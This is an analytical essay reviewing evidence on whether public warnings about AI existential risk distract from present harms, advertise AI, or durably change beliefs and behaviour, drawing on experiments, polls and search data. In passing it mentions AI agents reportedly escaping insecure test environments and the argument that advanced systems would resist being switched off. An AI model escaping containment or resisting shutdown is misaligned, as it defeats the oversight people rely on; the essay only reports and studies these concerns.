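Worry about catastrophe rose by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Most of the figures for present harms also rose, as one might expect if bad news about a technology makes people more suspicious of it generally. The exception was in the second study, where people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less if they happened (−0.42). Critics had feared this effect, and it fell just short of statistical significance after the correction. But in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every harm instead of just one, the figure was slightly positive. Its margin of error runs from about −0.2 to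 +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction but not with one of nearly half a point.

The paper's title is therefore a little bolder than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. The study is still good evidence, because the samples were large and participants were assigned their reading at random. Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, welcomed the paper and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

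Hoes and Gilardi also concluded that people care much more about present harms than about existential ones. In the University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried" about the present. The ratings support a narrower conclusion. Respondents thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than present harms, and that a catastrophe was less likely, but they rated the impact of both about the same. It is odd to give the end of humanity and a biased hiring system similar impact ratings. Perhaps respondents didn't have literal extinction in mind, or a ten-point scale couldn't capture the difference.

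A more important limit of the experiments is that people's ratings of a problem may not show whether they have been distracted from it. Being distracted from a problem means giving it less time and effort, which a person can do while still believing it is just as bad. Somebody might read about extinction and give this year's donation to a group that works on superintelligence because biased algorithms have become less salient to them, even though they are still as concerned about those algorithms as before. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and offered a petition in some of the experiments, but they base their conclusion on the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

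### Limited space in newsrooms and legislatures

Extinction warnings more plausibly distract institutions than individuals, because a committee can hold only so many hearings and a newspaper has only so many front pages. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The Lords accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

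Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms depends on where the extra attention comes from. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI a week, eight on present harms and two on extinction. After a famous scientist resigns with a warning, it runs twenty, ten on each. Present harms have fallen from 80% of the coverage to 50%, but the number of stories about them has risen from eight to ten. Critics who look at shares and defenders who count stories would both be right. The ten extra stories would have displaced coverage of other subjects, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

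*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) evaluates the charge of distraction by examining whether political leaders really concentrate on future AI, whether talk of existential risk is the cause, and whether that focus takes attention away from present harms. It concludes that the charge is largely unsupported, since attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown.

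Two events from the autumn of 2023 give mixed evidence on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the open letter on extinction, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. But at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held days later, three of the four discussions about risks were on subjects close to existential risk. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. Their choice could be a sensible division of labour or an example of the distraction that worries critics.

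Growing attention to present harms doesn't rule out distraction. ChatGPT made all AI topics more newsworthy, and bias might have received even more coverage if nobody had mentioned extinction. A researcher could look for distraction by comparing newspaper coverage of present harms in the weeks before and after an unexpected warning, such as Hinton's departure from Google. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether extinction warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

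Some critics object more to whom talk of catastrophe leads people to blame than to how much attention it gets. PBS interviewed Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, about the Hugging Face incident that had strongly impressed Engagious's focus groups. Khlaaf said the story of machines going rogue was the wrong one and a distraction from the real problem. The choice of story could matter a good deal, because people may ask what the agents wanted if they hear that the agents "escaped", but will ask who approved the hacking test if they hear that a company ran one in an insecure environment.

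Hou and colleagues asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI system itself by their responsibility for various harms. After reading the articles about catastrophe, people blamed developers about as much as before. In the main part of the experiment, 718 other people read neutral articles about AI, some of which described the systems in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions. The wording made little or no difference to whom they blamed. A single session can't rule out an effect from years of such language, but these results don't support the idea that stories about AI going wrong quickly lead people to blame developers less.

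### Do the warnings advertise the product?

The last criticism is that warnings advertise the technology. Saying that a product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may lead governments and investors to want it before their rivals get it. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make this argument about the industry's predictions of doom. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that wealthy countries' existential framing intensifies investment in the digital economy at the expense of people in poorer countries.

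Warnings do not seem to work as advertisements for AI among the general public. Hou and colleagues' readers thought worse of AI after reading about catastrophe. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* covers the suspicion that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident for publicity. It quotes a commentator who blamed technology executives themselves for the backlash against AI and the protests against data centres. He thought that hearing them call their products dangerous and a threat to jobs would "not really turn you into a cheerleader for AI".

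But investors, generals and corporate buyers are a different audience, and nobody appears to have tested how they respond to these warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, and a belief that AI is powerful is much of what an advertiser would want to create. Researchers could easily test this by showing one group of purchasing managers a product description, showing another group the same description with the maker's warning about superintelligence, and asking both what they would pay.

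The charge is also stronger against some speakers than others. An executive who warns of extinction while selling the system profits if listeners remember its power and forget the danger. Soares asks governments to ban superintelligence, so he is unlikely to be promoting it. But a listener who believes him about the power and not the danger might still buy shares in an AI company.

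## Do the effects last, and do people act on them?

A talk can raise someone's estimate of AI risk only briefly, and a person who stays worried may still do nothing about it. No study seems to have followed the audience of a talk about AI risk, or the readers of a book about it, for even a few months. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* ends with a survey taken just after the talk. Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, but did not check whether anyone acted.

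So far, the evidence on whether beliefs last comes from one set of interviews about AI, and from studies of a book about food and films about the climate. A researcher could feasibly run a long follow-up on AI talks. Flora, Saphir and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,241 students from a random sample of 49 schools before and after a school assembly about climate change, and a study of AI talks could do the same, then survey the audience again six months later.

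### Ninety-seven conversations about AI

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. In each interview, Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off, then debated the researcher's responses with them.

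Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers two yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to take some new action at work. If those shares refer to everyone who replied, they represent about 42 and 12 people.

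The response rate is unusually high, and the follow-up ended before ChatGPT's release put AI in the news every day, so that coverage can't explain the answers. But Gates didn't ask which way people's beliefs had moved, so a researcher who became more certain that the alarm was misplaced could also have answered yes. The researchers were answering the person who had spent an hour making the case to them, so some may have said yes out of politeness. There was no control group, and "new action" could mean anything from reading a paper to changing fields. These figures are also probably too high for talks, because a conversation can respond to each person's doubts and a lecture to 500 people cannot.

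During the interviews, Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said yes. That share is inflated because Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed unmoved or annoyed. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49 across 50 people. This could mean that the changes lasted or that agreeable people said yes both times.

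The interest researchers expressed in interviews was a poor guide to whether they later acted. Of 55 researchers who gave an answer about working on AI alignment, 13 were potentially interested. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates notes that none of the people who later reported a new action at work had said they were interested. With numbers this small, that would happen about one time in nine even if interest and action were unrelated, so it doesn't show that interested researchers are less likely to act.

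The interested researchers lacked something specific to do. Almost all said they would need more knowledge, a defined research question, or some incentive. Gates concluded that people who want to recruit AI researchers should bring them concrete problems close to their existing work. Many others assumed that governments or the leading companies were already dealing with the risk. A speaker could convince all these people of the danger without addressing their reasons for not acting.

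### A book about food, one year later

The best evidence on whether a book's effects last concerns a book about food, not AI. In the summer of 2007, the University of Pennsylvania sent Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a 464-page bestseller about where American food comes from, to each of its roughly 2,000 new students. The university chose the readers, so they hadn't sought out Pollan's message themselves. They also had a lecture and group discussions about the book when they arrived.

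In *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last*, Hormes, Rozin and colleagues (2013) surveyed 594 introductory psychology students at the start of that academic year and about 570 different students on the same course a year later. Students rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with seven statements. The table shows how much further the year group assigned the book leaned towards Pollan's view than the other students did in each survey.

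| Attitude | Gap in 2007 | Gap in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of the American food supply is declining | 1.95 | 0.54 |
| Opposed to subsidies that promote eating corn | 1.27 | 0.57 |
| Inclined to buy and eat organic food | 1.30 | −0.08 |
| Inclined to buy and eat local produce | 0.89 | −0.32 |
| Reluctant to eat meat | 0.87 | −0.16 |
| Committed to the environmental movement | 0.87 | −0.27 |
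| Distrust of major corporations | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Average of all seven | 1.11 | 0.07 |

After a year, the overall effect had almost disappeared, though about a quarter of the gap on the food supply and a little under half of the gap on corn subsidies remained. If a talk's effect on risk estimates faded at those rates, a rise of six percentage points would shrink to two or three after a year.

Only the first two gaps were statistically significant in either year, so the other five attitudes may not have changed much in the first place. The researchers' test statistics imply that only 40 to 50 of the 274 comparison students in 2007 answered the attitude questions, which would explain why a gap of 1.3 points on organic food could still be due to chance. Comparing the new students of each year gives stronger evidence. Those of 2008, who had not received the book, averaged 4.62 across the seven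 items, against 5.41 for those of 2007. So the book and the events around it very probably shifted opinion at first, unless something else changed between the two years.

Hormes and colleagues suggest that students' habits caused some of their attitudes to revert. A student who resolves to buy organic food has to shop differently every week, and after failing for a while may find it more comfortable to stop believing that it matters. Opposing a corn subsidy doesn't require students to change what they eat. The two beliefs that lasted were also fairly new to most students, who would seldom have heard arguments about corn.

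By this reasoning, a belief about superintelligence could last well, since few habits conflict with it. But it would last because people can hold it without changing what they do, which is a problem for campaigners who want them to act.

The researchers surveyed different students each year, so they could not tell whether everyone's attitudes faded a little or a few readers stayed convinced while the rest forgot. They also did not measure behaviour. Students reported whether they were "inclined to buy", but the researchers did not check what they bought.

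### What people did after seeing a climate film

*"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (Nolan, 2010) examines how Al Gore's 2006 documentary affected one sample of cinema-goers and another of students. People who watched the film knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned about the environment and were more willing to cut their emissions. A month later, though, the students' willingness had not necessarily turned into action. The students reported their own actions, and people tend to exaggerate their good deeds, so the gap between willingness and action may have been larger than it appeared.

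*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) used sales records rather than self-reports to test whether *An Inconvenient Truth* led people to buy carbon offsets. The records came from Carbonfund, a non-profit that spends buyers' money on projects such as wind power or tree planting. A payment of, say, $100 is meant to cancel out a year of the buyer's emissions. Jacobsen sorted 12,902 purchases made over 25 months by whether the buyer's postal district was within ten miles of one where a cinema had shown the film. If the film made people buy offsets, sales near those cinemas should have risen more than sales further away.

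Jacobsen found that purchases of carbon offsets rose by about 50% in June and July 2006 in zip codes near cinemas showing *An Inconvenient Truth*, relative to zip codes farther away. The two groups had followed similar trends before the film came out and did so again after it left cinemas, which makes other explanations unlikely. The effect seemed to shrink with distance, up to about 15 miles, roughly as far as people will drive to see a documentary. Cinemas in liberal areas were more likely to show the film, but Jacobsen found no sign that the effect was larger there.

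The effect was tiny in absolute terms. Carbonfund sold 544 offsets near cinemas in those two months, about 182 more than it would have sold otherwise, worth some $16,000. Carbonfund had at most 2.5% of the market, and if other sellers saw the same rise, the film led to about 7,300 extra purchases nationwide. The film took around $20 million at the box office over the same period, or about three million tickets at 2006 prices. That would be roughly one extra purchase for every 400 people who saw it.

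The effect was close to zero by October. Jacobsen also looked for a second rise in the summer of 2007, when the year-long offsets ran out, but found none. This is weaker evidence against renewals than it seems. Over the whole study, Carbonfund sold about 900 offsets near cinemas in an average two-month period, so even if all 182 of the film's customers had renewed, sales would have risen by only about a fifth, and a smaller number of renewals would have been hard to detect. Carbonfund also did not remind buyers that their year was up, so some may have forgotten.

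The longest follow-up of a film audience comes from Edinburgh. Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*, surveyed 241 viewers at one cinema immediately before and after they watched *The Age of Stupid* (2009), then again about ten weeks and fifteen months later. The film mixes documentary with a fictional story in which an old man in the ruined world of 2055 asks why people didn't save themselves while they could. The 104 viewers who completed the last survey had been more interested in climate change from the start than those who dropped out, which probably made the effects look more durable than they were.

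The effects faded anyway. The share of those 104 people who agreed that they could do something to stop climate change getting worse rose from 89% just before the film to 94% just after it, then fell to 88% ten weeks later and 87% after fifteen months. Motivation to act followed the same pattern. The share who believed it was worth lobbying politicians fell significantly, from 89% before the film to 80% at the end of the study. The UN climate conference in Copenhagen had ended without a binding treaty in the meantime, which may have caused the drop. Howell had no control group, so we can't tell whether people who never saw the film became just as discouraged.

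Howell also compared viewers' intentions with the behaviour they later reported. At ten weeks, 20 viewers said that because of the film they would not fly on holiday that year. Nine of them flew, whereas Howell would have expected ten to fly if their intentions had made no difference. People who had decided against flying for another reason, such as an older commitment or a lack of money, were much more likely to keep to that decision.

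The Edinburgh surveys also suggest that people may not reliably report what changed their behaviour. Between the third survey and the fourth, the share of respondents who credited the film with their switch to a green electricity tariff rose from 4% to 13%, although slightly fewer people were on such a tariff. For many actions, at least half of those who credited the film in the last survey had said a year earlier that they were already doing the same thing for other reasons. Some may really have increased their efforts late, but Howell thought it more likely that people had reinterpreted their past behaviour, and doubted that such answers could show what effect the film had.

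### How AI differs from food and climate

Gore's viewers could spend $100 on offsets that, on paper, cancelled out a year of their own direct emissions, and the film's closing credits suggested changing a light bulb or checking the tyres. People who hear a talk about existential risk from AI have no offset to buy. They can mostly take political action, such as writing to a representative, giving money to a campaign or joining a protest, none of which lets one person cancel out a share of the danger. One in 400 may therefore be an optimistic guide to how many listeners will do anything after a talk about AI. However, a few people in the audience have much more power than the rest because they write AI software, run companies or make laws, and one of them could matter more than thousands of offset buyers.

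Beliefs about AI may also fade more slowly than beliefs about food. Students who had read Pollan could go a year without hearing about corn subsidies, but someone who heard Soares at Harvard has since had a summer and autumn of news about AI agents breaking out of test environments, with each story a reminder of the talk. This news also makes persistence harder to study, because people who didn't attend the talk saw it too and may have become just as worried.

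### How people came to work on AI safety

Some people have acted on warnings about AI by making a career of preventing the danger. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, surveyed people in or near the field in 2020 and 2023. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, the respondents included employees of AI laboratories, staff of technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that over 60% said a particular fieldbuilding project had played a major part in their choice of career. Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people for the field, for instance through courses and fellowships, so the figure covers much more than talks and books.

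*EA Survey 2022* reports how respondents first heard of effective altruism as a whole, not AI safety, which is only one of the movement's causes. It found that 22.6% had first heard of the movement from somebody they knew, 13.5% from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 13.1% from a book, article or blog post. Podcasts had become a more common route. How people first heard of the movement may not be what persuaded them.

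This evidence all comes from people who joined the field, so it cannot show how often a book or talk makes someone join. Suppose 200,000 people read a book about AI risk and 100 of them go on to work in the field, alongside 100 colleagues who never read it. If everyone in the field were surveyed, half would say they had read the book, and many of them might call it decisive, but at most one reader in 2,000 joined because of it. The survey would leave out the other 199,900 readers, including any who might have joined but found the book so shrill that they stayed away.

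Some of the 100 would also have joined without the book. People drawn to the subject will read whatever is famous at the time, and if Bostrom had never written *Superintelligence*, they might now name Tegmark's *Life 3.0* instead. Faulty memory is another source of error, as it was in Edinburgh. The organizations asking also have an interest in the answer, since Coefficient Giving wanted to evaluate its own grants and 80,000 Hours works to steer people into this field.

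Medical researchers routinely solve part of this problem by asking the same question of people who didn't get the disease. A researcher could similarly match each person in AI safety with somebody of the same age and training who works on something else in machine learning, and ask both what they had read five years earlier. If 60% of the safety researchers and 50% of the others had read *Superintelligence*, the book probably made little difference to who joined the field. If only 10% of the others had read it, the case that it drew people in would be much stronger. The comparison still wouldn't distinguish people the book persuaded from people who read it because they were already interested, but it would be far more informative than asking only those who joined.

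Gates's interviews mostly avoid this problem because Gates started with a list of researchers and counted those who did nothing. Even if everyone who did not answer the follow-up also did nothing, about 12% of the 97 researchers took some new action. Surveys of what people plan to do are less useful. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports on 61 people connected with an introductory course on AI safety, the vast majority of whom said they would next look for a job, internship or fellowship. But the organisers announced the survey on LessWrong, where people tend to be interested in the subject already, and people who plan to apply for jobs may not get one.

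### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

The only AI experiment to measure what politicians did, not just what they said, was about much more ordinary concerns than extinction. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails, all inviting the legislator to an online seminar about AI that December.

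Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each email also stressed either economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical effects. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China and one about the arrest of an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a facial recognition error.

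In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff emailed stories or expert information about AI to state legislative offices. They counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a seminar, or attended it. Compared with a control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Emails about ethical issues and emails about economic ones also did equally well, regardless of party. Offices were more responsive in states with better-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

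Random assignment and a sample of thousands make this study much better evidence of cause and effect than anything else in this area, and the legislators did not know that anyone was studying their clicks. But the percentages are relative, so if 3 offices in 100 responded to the control email, a 34% rise would mean about 4 in 100. A link to a story about a wrongful arrest is also more interesting than the control email's link to a think tank's home page, so part of the increase may come from curiosity about the link. In many offices, an aide rather than the legislator reads the email.

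A click is also only an early sign of attention, and the experiment cannot show whether anyone's opinion or vote changed. The emails did not warn of losing control of AI, a subject that legislators in 2021 might have found intriguing or ignored. Researchers could repeat the experiment with such a warning as a third kind of story. Legislators' votes and the bills they sponsor are public, so the researchers could check a year later whether offices that received the warning had acted differently.

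### Leaders who credit a book or a film

Speakers and authors often hope to reach one powerful person, and a few such people have said that a book or film affected them. Elon Musk is the best-known case among executives. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The next year he helped found OpenAI.

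A reader who takes the danger seriously may decide that the safest course is to build the technology before somebody less careful does. OpenAI's founding added another competitor to the race that Yudkowsky and Soares now want to stop, so it is unclear whether it counts as a success for the book. Musk was also worried before he read the book, and had invested in DeepMind, he said, to keep an eye on the technology. The book may have given him better arguments for a view he already held.

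President Biden's case is similar. In the summer of 2023 he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI is the villain, and that October he signed his executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said afterwards that if Biden had not been concerned before the film, he saw plenty more to worry about in it. Reed's remark was more a joke than a causal claim, and the White House had already called in the heads of the leading AI companies in May, two months before the film opened.

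There is a clearer record of what legislators do after campaigners brief them. ControlAI, a campaign group, meets British parliamentarians to explain the risk of extinction and asks them to sign a public statement supporting binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 had signed. Signing is an observed action, and it is politically riskier than ticking a box in an anonymous survey, though much less risky than defying the party leadership in a vote. The politicians who agree to a meeting are also likely to be the most sympathetic, and some would have signed if ControlAI had just sent them the text.

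A group like this could measure the effect of its briefings at almost no extra cost. It cannot meet every legislator in the same month, so it could choose at random whom to approach first. If, by autumn, the legislators it approached in spring had signed more statements, asked more questions and proposed more amendments than those still waiting, the invitations and briefings would very probably be the reason.

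## How much of the public's concern comes from speakers and authors?

Most Americans now say they are worried about AI. National polls measure how worried people are and whether this changes over time, but they seldom show why, so polls alone usually can't show how much of the worry comes from speakers and authors who have spent years warning about AI.

### American opinion in late 2026

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast, but the share was much higher among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%).

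The same month, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As in the Yale poll of chief executives, people who thought the danger remote could still count as worried, so the 73% total doesn't show that most Americans agree with Hinton or Soares. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments.

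*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in all of them, though the wording mattered a good deal. In one survey, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, let people say they were equally concerned and excited; 37% did so, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser used only polls that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can join sometimes give badly wrong results. One open poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

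Americans are also more pessimistic than people in most other countries about what AI will do to jobs and online disinformation, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on a 32-country survey. Many of the best-known authors on AI risk work in the United States, so this fits the idea that they have influenced the public. But *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. The United States is one of those countries, so Americans might be just as worried if nobody there had written a book about AI causing human extinction.

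### Trends since 2021

A single poll can't show whether speakers changed the public's level of concern, so it helps to compare answers to the same question over several years. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited. YouGov (2023), a polling company, asked 20,810 Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and has polled on the subject several times since. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a figure for the same concern from a late-2024 survey of 1,110 adults.

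| Year | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | |
| 2022 | 38% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% in April, 43% in November |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% in November and December |
| 2025 | 50% | Higher in June than in March |
| 2026 | 52% | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

General concern about AI rose 14 points between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT's release, Hinton's departure from Google and the open letter on extinction all came within about six months of one another, around the same time as that rise, so nobody can tell from the poll which of them mattered. British polling has the same problem. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), which drew on six years of tracking, found a sudden rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, and mentioned both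 the new chatbots and the letter.

Better evidence comes from Pew's surveys of June 2025 and June 2026, because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *The AI Doc* both came out between them. The share of people who were mainly concerned about AI went from 50% to 52%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, Pew's question is about AI in daily life, and a reader who came to fear extinction may already have been counted as concerned.

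The question about the human race is closer to what the speakers talk about. Concern on that question fell by about ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, when the warnings were getting more publicity than ever, though differences in method may explain part of the fall. YouGov (2025) then found a rise between March and June 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares's book cannot have caused it because the book came out that September, but *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control, appeared in April and might have caused it.

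Politics seems to have shaped the newest figures. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. If speakers had simply persuaded whoever heard them, some conservatives should have become more worried too. Speakers may mostly reach liberals, but it seems more likely that many people adopted the view of their own political side, since Donald Trump opposes slowing AI down.

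### Worried people who rank AI below other issues

Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

Jain's figures also show only a weak connection between expecting extinction and ranking AI as a top issue. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who thought it likely and did. So about 7% of the people who expected extinction (2 out of 27) ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding alone could explain the difference. If these answers are sincere, a speaker could persuade a voter that AI will probably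 end the human race without making that voter much more likely to treat it as a priority.

Some of the answers probably don't reflect a real belief about AI risk. A person who ticks "likely" in an online poll may be expressing a general gloom about technology. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their lives, after which opinion can move quickly. A colleague of his worried that it would take a crisis to move opinion.

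A British survey from 2023 shows the same pattern in how people think about AI. In the week of that year's AI Safety Summit, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. Those shares had hardly changed since the previous survey, despite months of front-page warnings.

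The Argument's poll predates the Hugging Face incident and the autumn's warnings, so 6% may now be too low. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that data centres featured prominently in major races before November's midterm elections. About eight in ten adults in their poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people can call any number of things very important, so that figure is another measure of concern and doesn't show whether the ranking has changed.

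### Other reasons to worry

In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. The two groups were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons, so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything. If 30% of the population went from never using AI to using it often, and became as concerned as frequent users, the share of the public who are concerned would rise by about eight percentage points (0.30 × 26), even if nobody attended a talk. But use cannot be the whole explanation, because frequent users probably also read more about AI, and concern fell in 2024 while use was spreading.

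Fear for jobs has grown faster than almost any other concern about AI. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that, in Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share who feared for their own job rose from 21% to 30%. Somebody who fears unemployment may well answer "concerned" to every question about AI, including one about extinction. But the two fears can also move in opposite directions. In the spring of 2025, YouGov found that concern about the end of the human race had risen, while fewer people than before expected AI to cut jobs in their industry.

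In a March 2026 YouGov survey, more people were concerned about technology's effect on children's development (79%) than about a technology ending the human race (41%). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI data centres and 21% named job losses.

Pew's October 2026 survey, the latest national one, suggests that such worries account for much of this year's change. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that more people thought AI was moving too fast, and that negative expectations about its effects on the environment and schools rose sharply, with young adults driving the increase. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately avoid campaigning on data centres' water use, so they can hardly have caused the rise in environmental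 concern.

That leaves publicised incidents and the warnings from AI companies and their former staff, which came too close together to separate easily. The Hugging Face incident became public in the summer. By September, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and company heads were calling for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. It describes the poll as coming "in the wake of" the industry's warnings, but the phrase only gives the order of events.

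Quinnipiac's polls allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. The news in between evidently did not make people more pessimistic about their own lives, though it may have frightened them about humanity's future. People also have mixed reasons to listen to AI companies. In Quinnipiac's polling, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, but aQuinnipiac-distrusted company's warning about its own product can still be convincing because it sounds like an admission.

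Small changes between polls deserve little weight in any of these arguments. In early May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents gave that answer, or roughly 65% overall. An author whose book came out just before a rise of about six points would be tempted to take credit for it.

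### What people typed into Google

Internet search records show interest week by week, while polls come months apart. Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends to compare worldwide searches for three phrases from August 2021 to September 2025.

- "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the open letter came out, but from a very low base. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November had little effect on it.
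- "AI suicide" jumped after reports that a Belgian man had killed himself in 2023, and again after reports about an American teenager in October 2024 and another in August 2025.
- "AI regulation" stayed near zero throughout, including after the letter and the summit, until the reports of August 2025.

Interest in "AI extinction" also rose a little in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the interest in suicides. They conclude that the suicides, not the famous warnings, made people want regulation.

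When searches jump within days of a news story, the story very probably prompted them, and the letter of May 2023 did make some people curious about extinction. The search data are weaker evidence that the public ignored the warnings, because Google Trends does not publish the number of searches. It gives each phrase's share of all searches, scaled so that the highest point on the chart equals 100. A phrase that a great many people search for can therefore appear close to zero when it shares a chart with a more popular one.

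The results also depend on which search phrases are counted. Someone who hears Hinton on the radio may search for "Hinton" or "will AI kill us", and someone who reads a full article about the danger may not need to search at all. A search for "AI regulation" could come from a frightened parent, a student with an essay to write or a lawyer. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative, because searches react to news shocks and do not predict lasting political activity. Their figures stop in the month Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, so they can't be used to judge the effect of the book, the film or the incidents of 2026.

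### Why a bestseller followed by a rise proves little

Suppose a book about AI risk becomes a bestseller in September and public concern is higher in December. The book may have raised concern, but existing concern may also have helped make it a bestseller, since worried people buy books about what worries them and publishers commission books on subjects that already interest readers. The release of a new chatbot may also have increased both concern and sales.

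A direct effect would also be almost impossible to detect in a national poll. About a third of Soares's Harvard audience raised their estimates. If 500,000 Americans read the book and the same share became concerned for the first time, that would be about 167,000 people, or 0.06% of roughly 270 million adults. The margin of error in Labow's poll was 2.9 points, nearly fifty times as large. Any rise in concern big enough for a poll to detect must therefore include millions of people who did not read the book.

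Pew could help separate the causes because it surveys members of a standing panel. It could ask them each year which books, talks and films about AI they had come across, and check whether their concern rose before or after. This would identify people who were worried first, but not people whose growing interest in AI led them to the book.

A sudden warning offers a cleaner test. If a researcher at an AI company resigns while a poll is in progress, pollsters can compare the answers they collected in the days before and after. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference would have a margin of error of about four points, so the method could detect a large effect but would miss a small one. It would also need a week without other big AI news, and there were few such weeks in 2026.

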